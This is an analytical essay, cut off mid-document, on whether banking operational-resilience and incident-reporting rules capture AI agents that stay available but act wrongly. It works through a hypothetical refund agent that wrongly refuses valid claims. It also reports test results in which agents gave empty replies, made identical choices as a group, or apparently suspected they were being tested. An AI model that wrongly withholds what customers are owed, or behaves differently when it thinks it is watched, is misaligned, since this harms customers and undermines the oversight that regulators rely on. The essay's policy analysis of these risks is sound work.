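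Some agents became unavailable. In clinic teams whose agents couldn't message one another, those built on GPT-5.6-terra often sent nothing but empty replies. The software retired an agent after five empty replies in a row, and 75 calls then went unanswered. Ordinary monitoring would catch this failure, but it would miss the urgent patients who got an answer without an appointment.

Agents can also fail as a group because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that saw the same record and had to spread their requests so that the group could complete up to eight jobs. All nine agents in a group also received the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other. The experimenters used the same set of prompts in both conditions and changed only which agents were grouped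 together.

With the model Sol, groups that shared a number completed 5.12 jobs on average, and groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Yet the agents chose option A almost equally often, in 160 of 216 requests when they shared a number and 158 when they didn't. Anyone who tested the agents one at a time would have found practically no difference. The harm came from agents in the same group making the same choice at once. Different numbers didn't help Haiku, whose agents chose A whatever number they were given.

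Financial markets could have this problem on a larger scale if many firms build agents on the same few models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is investigating this with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules, to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June and had not published results, so for now it shows that central banks are concerned, not that harm has occurred.

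### How far this applies to banks

The vending machine and clinic examples show that agents can act wrongly while the service keeps running, which is all the first premise requires. They don't show how often this would happen in a bank's refund service, and there are reasons to expect a lower rate there than in these tests.

Many of the tests put models under unusual pressure, and the cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards in released products. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. However, those filters detect cyber attacks, so an agent that refuses too many refunds would not trigger them.

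Test results may also be a poor guide to how models behave at work, because some models suspect they are being tested. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) described this for Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*.

There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in everyday use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are not typical employers. Few UK financial firms let agents act with little human involvement, so there have been few chances for this sort of harm to occur in a bank. A short record without incidents would be weak evidence of what happens once agents have more authority.

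Agents are also still poor at some real work. In late November, Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of 15 real businesses in a test called Make Me a Million-Bench. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is a short time to start a business, but these results are far below the profits in the simulation.

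The most reassuring expert judgement also depends on this kind of limit. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

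AI agents' limited capability is a reasonable defence against catastrophe for as long as it lasts, but it does little to protect customers claiming refunds. Any model good enough for a bank to put in charge of refunds can wrongly refuse a £200 claim, because doing so takes no more skill than correctly refusing one.

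## What an impact tolerance measures

The second premise, that operational resilience rules mainly measure interruption, depends on the wording of the final UK rules. For banks and insurers, the fullest guide is the PRA's *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), a supervisory statement that explains how the PRA expects firms to follow its binding rules. The FCA's equivalent is *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a handbook chapter that contains both rules and guidance.

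Both took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances. The regulators wrote these rules before AI agents were a concern for banks and have not changed them much since they took effect. In August 2026 every paragraph of SS1/21 was still dated 31 March 2022, and the FCA's only later edits, from April 2024, concern which firms and activities its chapter covers.

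### Identifying the service

A firm starts by identifying its important business services. The PRA expects a fairly short list of services for outside users, each narrow enough that the firm can set a tolerance for it and test it. "Mortgages" is too broad because it covers a collection of services. The FCA treats access to an online mortgage account and mortgage banking by phone as two separate services.

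The refund service might not be on the list. The PRA is concerned with services whose disruption could threaten the firm's safety and soundness or, for the largest firms, the stability of the UK financial system. Even a complete halt to refunds would leave only £1.6 million a day unpaid, which a large bank could absorb for some time. The FCA also counts harm to customers, but only if the harm is "intolerable". The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021), the policy statement that accompanied its final rules, describes this as harm from which customers can't easily recover, for instance because the firm can't put them back into the correct financial position. A bank that eventually repays £200 may not have caused harm of that kind, though this is less clear if the customer missed a rent payment in the meantime.

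Still, a bank could reasonably list the service. Firm B, a fictional insurance intermediary in the FCA's policy statement, lists claims handling. For motor insurance, it tolerates two days of disruption to its website and contact centre, because customers may need a courtesy car soon after an accident. The limit applies to the time customers can't reach the firm, so if an AI agent answered at once but wrongly refused the courtesy car, the error wouldn't count towards the two days.

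### Setting the tolerance

The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service. The two regulators define the term almost identically but set the limit at different points.

| | PRA | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| What the tolerance limits | The "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to an important business service | The same |
| How the firm measures it | By a length of time and any other relevant metrics | The same |
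| Where the limit lies | The first point at which disruption would put at risk the firm's safety and soundness, UK financial stability (largest firms only) or the protection of policyholders (insurers only) | The point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to one or more clients, or put at risk the financial system or orderly markets |

A bank supervised by both regulators may need two tolerances for one service. In one PRA example, a firm that holds securities for customers decides that a disruption would harm them after six hours, because they couldn't settle their trades, and would endanger its own reputation after eight.

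In its rules for banks, the PRA defines "impact tolerance" and "important business service" but not "disruption", and much of the argument turns on that word. Several paragraphs of SS1/21 make most sense if a disruption is an outage:

- Every tolerance must include a time limit (3.6), such as 24 hours or the end of the day.
- A firm should add other metrics where appropriate, but the PRA's examples count interrupted transactions (3.6, 3.11) or the share of normal capacity that the service still delivers (3.12).
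- A firm may set its tolerance by imagining the service unavailable and asking when serious harm would begin (3.7). If the answer is five days, the tolerance must fall within five days.
- The tolerance applies to a single disruption, however often disruptions happen (3.13).

Some firms objected to the compulsory time limit during the consultation. Two told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that it could turn the exercise into one of compliance, using a metric that wasn't the best measure of the disruption. The PRA kept the limit because it wanted firms to plan for continuity and to be somewhat consistent with each other. The Financial Conduct Authority also kept it, but accepted cost, transaction volumes and the number of customers affected as possible additional metrics. It also suggested combining a time limit with a certain level of customer complaints.

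A complaints metric comes closest to measuring the kind of harm the refund agent causes, but it counts only the customers who realise that the bank made a mistake. If one in twenty of them complained, the bank would receive five extra complaints a day from a service that handles 10,000 claims.

The single-disruption rule is also awkward here. If each wrong refusal is a separate disruption, the bank has had 9,000 tiny ones and may ignore how often they occur. They become serious only if the bank treats them as one 90-day disruption. Their common cause links them, but the PRA tells firms not to consider causes when they set a tolerance (3.5). Some respondents warned the FCA that several disruptions close together could do more harm than any one of them. The FCA recognised this possibility but still told firms to base each tolerance on a single disruption.

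### Mapping, testing and reporting

Next, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. An AI agent would appear on the map as technology. The bank would still be responsible for staying within its tolerance if an outside company supplied the agent. The PRA wants firms to consider what would happen if critical resources became unavailable, and to check whether those resources are "fit for purpose" (5.2). A careful bank could use the second check to examine how well its agent judges claims.

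The firm then tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The PRA tells firms to focus these tests on response and recovery rather than on preventing incidents (6.1). It suggests making a scenario more severe by removing more resources, or removing one for longer (6.9). That works well for a power cut, but removing the refund agent would end the wrong refusals. A harder test of this service would keep the agent running and make its errors rarer or more convincing.

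Finally, the board approves the list of services, the tolerances and a written self-assessment. The self-assessment covers the tests, the scenarios in which the firm would miss its tolerance and the weaknesses still to be fixed. The FCA also expects a firm to notify it of any missed tolerance, a duty separate from the incident reporting rules. The refund bank's board could read an accurate account of its standby systems and recovery times and learn nothing about wrong refusals.

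### The integrity clause

A defender of the rules can answer much of this with paragraph 6.6, where the PRA states that a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and tells firms to test their recovery plans for integrity as well as availability. The PRA also accepts in paragraph 3.15 that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure the underlying data is sound. On this view, the outages in SS1/21 are only illustrations, and the rules already cover a refund agent that refuses valid claims.

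The FCA's rules and guidance support this. Firms should consider any loss of data integrity when they set a tolerance, and should consider testing a scenario in which critical data has been corrupted, deleted or manipulated. If a firm resumes a compromised service, such as one that could spread a computer virus, the FCA does not count the service as within tolerance. One respondent to the consultation argued that firms needed thresholds for services that deteriorate without stopping, and the FCA agreed that a service can keep operating while degraded.

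Even the instruction to ignore causes can help the defender, because a bank that sets a limit on wrong refusals can apply it without first working out whether a misaligned agent or a broken scanner caused them.

The defender's best support is another of the FCA's fictional firms, an asset manager called Firm C. It tests what would happen if an inaccurate order entered its system while markets were volatile, and finds that it would lose a lot of money, partly because it has too few people to catch the error. Firm C responds by improving its trade monitoring and reducing the number of platforms it trades on. It also has a £30 million threshold for payouts on trade errors. In this example from a regulator, nothing has stopped, the harm is a sum of money, and the firm learns that it must notice mistakes sooner.

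This strongly suggests that the rules can cover wrong action, but Firm C is a poor model for the refund bank. Firm C couldn't identify one overall tolerance for its service, and it took the £30 million threshold from its existing limit for trade errors, which has no time limit. Its test also involves a single bad order, which staff could check against the client's request. The refund agent would take 1,500 days, or more than four years, to cost customers £30 million, so the bank would have to choose a far smaller figure.

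### What the clause leaves open

"Integrity" may not cover a correct record of a wrong decision. The instruction in paragraph 6.6 is to test the "availability and integrity of resources", and the example in 3.15 and the FCA's test scenario both concern data. But the key sentence of 6.6 concerns the integrity of the service itself, and the PRA describes a business service as one that delivers a specific outcome to a user. A customer whose valid claim is refused has not received that outcome. The wider reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since customers lose the same money whether the data or the decision is wrong, but a bank could defend the narrower one.

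The difference can even depend on how the bank labels its records. When the refund service refuses a valid claim, an entry that reads "refused" is true, but "claim invalid" is false, and a fraud check that later relies on it will use bad data. On the narrow reading, the fraud check would then have an integrity problem, but the refund service that caused it would not.

It is also unclear when the tolerance period would start. An outage is usually discovered soon after it begins, so the starting point rarely matters much. But suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses refunds for 90 days before a member of staff notices, and the bank stops it six hours later. The bank has overrun a 24-hour tolerance by more than 89 days if the period starts at the first wrong refusal, but has met it with 18 hours to spare if the period starts at discovery.

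The PRA's rule requires a firm to specify how long it can tolerate a disruption, which suggests measuring from the first wrong refusal. Measuring from the discovery would also give a bank a reason not to look for errors. But neither regulator says this explicitly for a service that never stopped.

The regulators give no figure for "insufficient". It can't mean any error, or every bank would always be outside its tolerance. A bank might use the PRA's capacity metric and decide not to tolerate less than, say, 95% of normal capacity for 24 hours. If it counts only correct decisions as capacity, the refund agent delivers 99%. If it looks only at valid claims, the agent correctly pays 7,900 out of 8,000, or 98.75%. Both figures are well within the bank's tolerance, even though it treats wrong decisions as lost capacity.

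That changes if the errors fall on a small group, as when the agent refused half of all valid claims with foreign-language receipts. A 95% limit applied to those customers alone would be breached on the second day. The FCA's definition allows such a limit because it covers intolerable harm to "any one or more" of a firm's clients. But the FCA decided that firms don't need separate tolerances even for vulnerable customers, as long as they consider those customers when setting the general tolerance.

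### Both readings applied to the refund agent

Suppose the bank resolves these doubts strictly. It lists the refund service as important, sets a 24-hour tolerance that starts at the first wrong refusal, and decides that 100 wrong refusals a day are too many.

| | Outage reading | Integrity reading |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a disruption | Customers get no decisions | The agent refuses 100 valid claims a day |
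| When the 24 hours run out | Never, because the clock never starts | On the second day, after about 100 wrong refusals worth £20,000 |
| What the FCA expects | Nothing | Notice of the missed tolerance |
| What the bank does | Nothing | Nothing, because nobody has noticed |
| Customers' losses by day 90 | £1.8 million | £1.8 million |

The integrity reading implies that a bank must be able to detect a misaligned agent within a day. The rules require a bank to make sure it *can* stay within its tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption, and it can't end wrong refusals within 24 hours unless it notices them within 24 hours. Putting the bank in breach, as this reading does, doesn't by itself get anyone their money back sooner, but a supervisor could ask the bank to show, before anything goes wrong, that it can detect such an agent in time.

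This reply works only if a misaligned agent is a severe but plausible scenario. It is plausible enough by now, since the PRA suggests that firms draw on incidents in other sectors, and AI agents broke into several companies' systems in 2026. Severity is more of a problem, because a bank looking for a severe scenario would probably imagine an agent that refuses half of all valid claims, which staff and customers would soon notice. The bank could pass that test easily and never test an agent that refuses one in eighty.

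The rules are more useful once somebody has noticed the wrong refusals. FCA guidance is that a firm generally shouldn't keep to its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients, so the bank needn't leave the agent running just to avoid an outage. But stopping it isn't an obvious choice, because sparing 100 customers a day a wrong refusal would mean delaying payment to 7,900 others until the bank found another way to decide claims.

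The FCA allows a firm to resume a degraded service if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of keeping it shut. The refund agent might meet that condition, particularly if the bank promised to review every refusal later. But in its 2021 policy statement the FCA also wanted the firm to assess whether the service could resume safely without causing further detriment, and an agent that was still refusing valid claims would fail that test. Managers may also hesitate to suspend the service because an outage would be much more visible than the wrongful refusals.

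### How supervisors treat integrity in practice

Duncan Mackinnon of the Bank of England said in a speech that the PRA expected firms to assume that disruption had already occurred and to include data integrity in their scenarios (reported in Financial Institutions News, 2022).

The Bank built its 2022 cyber stress test around such a scenario. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes an imaginary attacker who, with help from a malicious insider, changes payee details at two firms at once to redirect retail payments. As with the refund agent's errors, a payment can go through on time and still reach the wrong person.

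But the firms in the exercise already knew about the attack. The scenario had them detect and confirm it outside business hours, and the test did not examine the controls that would have prevented or detected it. Breeden and Mackinnon explained that this followed the resilience policy of assuming that disruption has occurred. The exercise therefore began roughly where the refund agent's 90 days end. Its lessons were about what to do next, such as coordinating with other firms, rerouting payments and finding clean data from which to restore the service. (It was also voluntary and done on paper, with no pass mark.)

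One public tolerance is a deadline set by the Financial Policy Committee, which expects the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, updated in July 2026, the committee makes an exception where restoring a service would harm financial stability or is impossible. It added the exception after the 2022 test reinforced its view that trying to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. A payment that reached a fraudster on the due date presumably wouldn't count as complete, but the published tolerance doesn't specify how many payments may go astray.

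More recent supervision has also concentrated on outages and attacks. In March 2026 the FCA published observations from its review of firms' self-assessments. It cited outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and cyber attacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op, as plausible scenarios for testing. It noted that firms had invested in standby data centres, secure data vaults and backups that nobody can alter. The vaults and backups protect integrity by letting a firm restore data after an attacker has damaged it, but they wouldn't reveal that an agent was misjudging claims.

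One of the FCA's criticisms slightly supports the integrity reading. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026) reports that some firms had not set distinct tolerances for consumer harm and market integrity. "Market integrity" here means sound and orderly markets, not correct data. But in 2021 the FCA had asked for a single tolerance at whichever of the two limits came first, so it now seems to want tolerances that follow particular kinds of harm more closely. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026), the FCA also considered it good practice to use scenario tests to inform tolerances. A bank that ran such a test on its refund agent might well find that a time limit alone was no use.

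Outsiders can't easily tell how many banks have set a limit on wrong results, because firms must give their self-assessments to the regulators on request but don't have to publish them. The Bank of England could find out fairly easily, since its supervisors already review any metrics that firms have set alongside the compulsory time limit.

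## What other resilience standards count as an incident

A bank sets its own impact tolerances, so it could leave wrong refusals out of them. It has less choice about what it reports to regulators, because reporting rules define an incident for every firm. Several of these rules, and some international standards, describe disruption more broadly than SS1/21 does.

The refund agent is a good test case for these standards because the dates of its failure are known. It first wrongly refuses claims on day 1, a member of staff notices at the end of day 90, and the bank stops the agent six hours later, on day 91.

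### Whether wrong refusals are an incident

New UK reporting rules take effect on 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) explains that the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England will share one definition. An operational incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations in such a way that it:

- disrupts the delivery of a service to an end user outside the firm, or
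- affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data relating or belonging to such a user.

The service doesn't have to be on the firm's list of important business services, so a bank that had left refunds off would still have to consider reporting. Events with the same root cause can also count as one incident, so the 9,000 wrong refusals could be treated together. This avoids the problem that SS1/21 creates by applying a tolerance to one disruption at a time.

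Both regulators give an example in which the systems keep running. The Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance on the new rules, SS1/26, describes an analyst who uploads the wrong payment configuration file. The end-of-day reconciliation, which compares records to find transactions that don't match, fails to flag the problem. The firm then sends wrong settlement instructions, many transactions fail or arrive late, and money goes to the wrong users. Staff have to unwind the transactions by hand, which keeps users from their money for longer.

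This is fairly close to the refund agent case, since a system carries out wrong instructions and the usual check misses them. But a working reconciliation would have caught the bad file. It wouldn't catch a wrong refusal, because no money moves when the agent refuses a claim, so the bank's records still match.

The part of the definition about data also supports counting this as an incident. The PRA counts data "becoming inaccurate or incomplete" as a failure to safeguard it, and an entry that marks a valid claim as invalid is inaccurate data about a customer. A bank could still object that its operations ran as usual, since the definition requires a disruption to operations even when data is affected. The configuration file makes that objection rather weak. The reporting form fits less well, because it divides integrity loss into manipulation, corruption and destruction, and none of these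 describes an accurate record of a bad decision.

The European Union sets a stricter test in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in 2022 for banks, insurers and other financial firms. An "ICT-related incident" (ICT stands for information and communication technology) must both compromise the security of network and information systems and harm data or services. Wrong refusals harm the service, but it is much less clear that they compromise security, because the bank gave the agent access to the claims system and permission to refuse claims.

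DORA takes its definition of security from NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. NIS2 defines security as the ability of systems to resist events that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services those systems offer. The definition doesn't require an attacker or a break-in. If rejecting valid claims counts as a loss of a refund service's integrity, an AI agent that rejects them has compromised security while using only the access it was properly given.

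The detailed criteria for DORA suggest a narrower reading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) describes a loss of data integrity as a "non-authorised modification" that makes data inaccurate or incomplete, but the bank authorised the agent to record refusals. Arguing that the bank authorised it to refuse only invalid claims would stretch the phrase a long way, because every clerical error would then be an unauthorised modification too. The wider reading is more plausible if it rests on the integrity of the service rather than of the data. This problem would not arise with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke in.

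A bank may not need to settle any of this, because DORA has a separate category for payment-related incidents at banks and payment firms, "whether ICT-related or not". This category has no security condition and requires only an adverse effect on payment-related data or services. If the refunds are for disputed card payments, the wrong refusals probably qualify. If they are for something else, such as a cancelled insurance policy, the bank still has to settle the security question.

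ISO 22301, an international business continuity standard that organisations in any industry can adopt, has the widest definition. Its 2019 edition treats a disruption as an incident that causes an unplanned, negative departure from the expected delivery of products and services. The refund agent meets this definition on day 1. But the time limits that organisations set under the standard are of little use for an activity that never stopped, because they cover how long the organisation could go without the activity before the effects became unacceptable, and how soon it should resume the activity at a minimum capacity.

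### Whether the harm is large enough to report

Under the UK rules, a firm reports an incident to the FCA if it reasonably believes that the incident poses a risk of one of the following:

- intolerable harm to consumers, from which they can't easily recover
- harm to the safety and soundness of the firm or other market participants
- harm to market stability, market integrity or confidence in the financial system

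The PRA's thresholds cover the same risks as its impact tolerances, such as a threat to the firm's own soundness.

Some firms asked the FCA for numerical reporting thresholds. The FCA refused because the same figures would have to suit firms of very different sizes and could become too complex. The bank therefore has to judge for itself whether to report. Most customers would recover once the bank repaid their £200, so the refund agent's errors could well be an operational incident that the bank doesn't have to report.

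The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), the guidance to the new rules, gives figures in some case studies for payment firms. In one, a software change prevents more than £5 million of payments. In another, a supplier's failure stops more than 50,000 users from receiving income. The refund agent would take about 250 days to reach the first figure and 500 days to reach the second. These figures are illustrations rather than thresholds. In all the case studies, users lose access to their accounts or can't make or receive payments.

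Guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) gives a stronger reason to report. The PRA expects a report when an incident could cause a firm to fail to meet its legal and regulatory obligations, and refusing thousands of valid claims might well do that. The guidance also mentions disruptions that cause "mounting detriment" to customers. But these factors are meant to help a firm judge the risk to its own soundness, and £1.8 million is unlikely to endanger a large bank, though a cautious one would probably tell its supervisor anyway.

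DORA does set numerical thresholds for major incidents. The European Commission's 2024 regulation classes an incident as major if it affects critical services, which include any supervised financial service, and crosses at least two of the thresholds below. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss is enough by itself. The dates assume that every claim comes from a different customer and that the bank counts wrong refusals cumulatively from day 1.

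| DORA threshold | When the refund agent crosses it |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients | Day 1,001, because the share stays at 1% |
| Affected transactions above 10% of the daily average | Day 11, if each claim counts as a transaction |
| Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients | Probably the first few days, at about five complaints a day |
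| Incident lasts more than 24 hours | Day 2 |
| Service is down for more than 2 hours | Never while the agent is running |
| Effects in two or more EU countries | Day 1 if it has customers in both, otherwise never |
| Data loss that harms business objectives or compliance | Never, if integrity means protection from unauthorised changes |
| Costs and losses to the firm above €100,000 | About day 5, if the bank counts the redress it will owe |

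The agent therefore crosses two thresholds, duration and complaints, within days. These are surprisingly low thresholds for a service that is right 99% of the time. It is unclear whether wrong refusals count as an incident at all under DORA, whereas under the UK rules they probably do but may not be serious enough to report.

The European Commission also measures an incident's duration from the moment it occurs, while SS1/21 leaves the starting point open. If a firm learns that an incident began before anyone detected it, the firm counts from the first trace in its logs or other records. Smaller incidents with the same apparent root cause can together count as a major one if they happen at least twice in six months, and most firms must check for such patterns monthly.

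The bank would work out all these dates afterwards. On day 5 it would have a couple of dozen complaints that nobody had connected. The economic threshold gives particularly poor warning because it counts only the firm's own costs, and the wrong refusals save the bank £20,000 a day until it accepts that it owes customers redress.

Reporting under DORA could still help those customers. When a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must tell them without undue delay once it becomes aware of the incident. A customer who had assumed the bank was right to refuse a claim would then have a reason to challenge the decision.

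For sectors outside finance, NIS2 requires a report when an incident causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. That damage doesn't have to come from an outage. A hospital whose AI booking agent answered urgent patients promptly but gave them no appointment might have to report the failure, if a regulator accepted that the service had lost its integrity. Banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead, because DORA takes precedence for financial firms.

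In the United States, the three federal banking regulators adopted a notification rule in 2021. It defined an incident as an event that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. A bank had to notify its regulator if the incident had materially disrupted or degraded its business, or was reasonably likely to, for example by affecting services to a material portion of its customers. "Degraded" can describe a service that is still running, but wrongly deciding one refund claim in a hundred would hardly affect a material portion of a bank's customers. In 2020, the same regulators had published guidance on operational resilience for the largest banks. It used a tolerance for disruption, as the UK does, but added no legal requirements.

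### Limits that firms set in advance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, published principles for operational resilience in 2021. They define a bank's tolerance for disruption as the level of disruption from any type of operational risk that it is willing to accept in severe but plausible scenarios. The committee has long defined operational risk to include losses from inadequate or failed internal processes and systems, so the principles cover a broad range of causes, including a misaligned agent. But they apply through national regulators rather than binding banks directly, and they set no numerical threshold or reporting deadline, so they would not require the bank to act on the refund agent by any particular date.

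Australia is more specific. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) is the current version of the rules from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. For each critical operation, a firm must set three limits:

- the longest disruption it would tolerate
- the most data it would accept losing
- the minimum service it would keep up under alternative arrangements during a disruption

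An insurer must treat claims processing as critical unless it can justify leaving it out, so an insurance version of the refund agent would be more certain to be covered than under the UK rules. The limits are a poor fit for an agent that stays available but acts wrongly. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) explains the first as how long a service can be unavailable, and the second as how much data a firm can lose, measured in time. A firm could include accuracy in the minimum service level, but that level applies while the firm is working under alternative arrangements, and the bank has no reason to switch to those until it knows that the agent is wrong.

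The rest of CPS 230 is wider, and requires firms to manage conduct risk and data risk, monitor whether their controls work, and fix the weaknesses they find. APRA can also choose a scenario for a firm's continuity exercise, so it could make an insurer rehearse for an AI agent that wrongly refuses one claim in eighty. It can set tolerance levels itself where it sees heightened risk.

In an April letter to the industry, APRA (2026) warned that firms' operational resilience practices were not keeping pace with their adoption of AI. It proposed no additional requirements at that stage, but expected firms to close the gap between the power of the technology and their ability to monitor and control it.

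### When the clock starts

UK firms will have to report incidents as soon as practicable, which the regulators expect to be within 24 hours of the firm determining that an incident meets a threshold. Payment service providers have four hours from first detecting the incident. The FCA wanted faster reports because many firms had been reporting incidents several days after detecting them.

When an app goes down, a bank can detect the problem and judge its seriousness within an hour or so. Assessing the refund agent's errors would take longer. The employee who notices something odd on day 90 may have seen only a handful of bad refusals. The bank would have to review old claims to count the rest, and perhaps rule out a faulty scanner. If that took three weeks, the 24 hours would start around day 111, and the bank would still be on time.

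DORA limits this delay somewhat. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires firms to report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A firm that takes longer than a day to classify the incident must report it within four hours of classifying it. The refund bank would report on day 91 if it classified the incident quickly, and later if it didn't.

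Under CPS 230, a firm must notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that it judges likely to have a material effect on its finances or its critical operations. It must also notify APRA within 24 hours of a disruption that goes outside its tolerance, with no reference to when the firm became aware of it. If wrong refusals counted as a disruption, the bank could miss the 24-hour deadline months before it knew there was anything to report.

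On the UK form, the FCA requires the time of detection but makes the time of occurrence optional. The form calculates the duration from the occurrence if the bank has entered it, and otherwise from the detection. The refund agent's incident would therefore last 90 days and six hours if the bank entered the time of occurrence, and six hours if it didn't.

| Standard | What it measures | Does integrity appear? | Is there a number? | When the clock starts | Would the bank report the refund agent? |
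|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reporting rules, from March 2027 | Disrupted services and harm to users' data | Yes | No general threshold | When the firm determines that a threshold is met (24 hours) | Perhaps, on day 91 or weeks later |
| DORA | Harm to data or services, with a security test for ICT incidents | Yes | Yes, including 24 hours and €100,000 | Duration from occurrence; report from classification (4 hours), within 24 hours of awareness | Probably, if the refunds are payment-related, from day 91 |
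| Basel principles, 2021 | Disruption to critical operations | Yes, mainly for data and cyber risk | No, each bank sets its own | No reporting deadline | No duty to report |
| CPS 230 | Length of disruption, data loss and minimum service | Not in the three limits | Each firm sets its own | Awareness (72 hours), or breach of tolerance (24 hours) | Probably not |
| ISO 22301 | Departure from expected delivery | Not by name, but wrong results fit | Each organisation sets its own | No reporting deadline to a regulator | No, though it is a disruption from day 1 |
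| NIS2 | Harm to data or services | Yes, for both | None in the directive's general test | Awareness of a significant incident (24 hours) | Not for a bank, which uses DORA |
| US rule, as adopted in 2021 | Material disruption or degradation of banking | Yes | No | When the bank determines that it must notify (36 hours) | Probably not |

### Near misses

If a reviewer catches the agent's first ten wrong refusals and the bank pays those customers the same afternoon, the new UK process doesn't require a report, because the incident stayed below the thresholds. The FCA's guidance classes incidents that a firm contained in time as near misses, along with failed attacks. A firm should still consider whether its general duty to keep the regulator informed applies.

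Firms had asked for near misses to be left out, which is sensible for failed cyber attacks, because large banks face so many that reporting them would make the serious incidents harder to spot. A near miss with an AI agent could be more informative, because other banks may be using the same model to decide refunds. If the first bank reported its ten wrong refusals, the regulator could warn the others to check their own refusals.

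Other regimes go a little further. APRA requires firms to record near misses and consider them when assessing their controls, but not to report each one. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. DORA lets firms voluntarily report significant cyber threats, but an agent that misjudges claims doesn't fit that category well.

### Which standards fit the argument badly

The second premise was that operational resilience rules mainly measure interruption. CPS 230 supports this best, since its three limits concern stoppages, data loss and operating during a disruption. The definition in ISO 22301 supports it least, because it covers a wrong refusal even when there is no outage. The UK's configuration file example is also hard to reconcile with the premise.

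DORA is the most serious counterexample because its wider view of resilience imposes legal duties. Its definition of digital operational resilience includes the quality of financial services and their continued provision. A function can be critical because its "defective" performance would put a firm in breach of its obligations. The European Union also asked its financial supervisors to draft testing standards covering scenarios in which quality falls to an unacceptable level. These provisions can't all be dismissed as loose wording about integrity to defend the premise.

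The premise is more defensible as a claim about what firms have to count. None of these standards specifically requires a bank to sample its refusals and estimate how many are wrong. DORA comes closest, because it requires firms to have early warning indicators and ways to detect anomalous activity promptly. But its examples for monitoring anomalous behaviour are network use patterns, hours, IT activity and unknown devices, and the refund agent would look normal on all four.

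## Whether conduct, model and AI rules already cover wrong action

The third premise was that other rules do not fill the gap. The sceptic replies that other rules already forbid refusing valid claims, so the resilience rules need only cover outages. A bank that had withheld customers' refunds for 90 days would have little defence in showing that its systems had stayed available.

This objection is strong, and much of it holds for customers in the UK. The test is what each of the other regimes would have required the bank to do about the refund agent before day 90.

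### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty is the FCA's main set of rules on how firms treat retail customers. It took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. In its summary for firms using AI, the FCA lists duties to design products that meet customers' needs and offer fair value, communicate clearly and give proper support. Firms must also act in good faith and avoid causing foreseeable harm.

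Wrongly refusing 100 refunds a day harms customers, and a bank would struggle to call that harm unforeseeable now that AI models have withheld refunds in published tests. Firms must also monitor their customers' outcomes, including whether some groups do worse than others. A bank that did this well would notice that its agent refused half of all valid claims with foreign-language receipts. A firm that finds it has caused harm must put things right, with compensation where appropriate.

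Some customers have more specific rights. An insurer must not unreasonably reject a claim. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after learning of it. If the refund agent handled such payments, each wrong refusal would make the bank miss that deadline. But the deadline applies to each claim separately, and doesn't limit how long the bank can take to notice that it is refusing 100 valid claims a day.

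The Duty requires firms to monitor outcomes "regularly" but sets no fixed interval. A bank that reviewed its refund decisions every quarter could find the problem on day 90 and argue that its monitoring had worked. With monthly reviews, it would have found the problem after 3,000 wrong refusals worth £600,000.

The Duty also sets no acceptable error rate. Suppose that before the bank introduced the agent, its staff refused 150 valid refund claims a day. The bank could then reasonably present the agent's 100 a day as an improvement. A supervisor might reply that the agent's errors all favour the bank, but the rules contain no figure that would settle the disagreement.

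Compensation is hard to deliver because the bank has to find the 9,000 valid claims among the 189,000 that the agent refuses in 90 days. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each takes 31,500 hours of staff time.

### Personal responsibility

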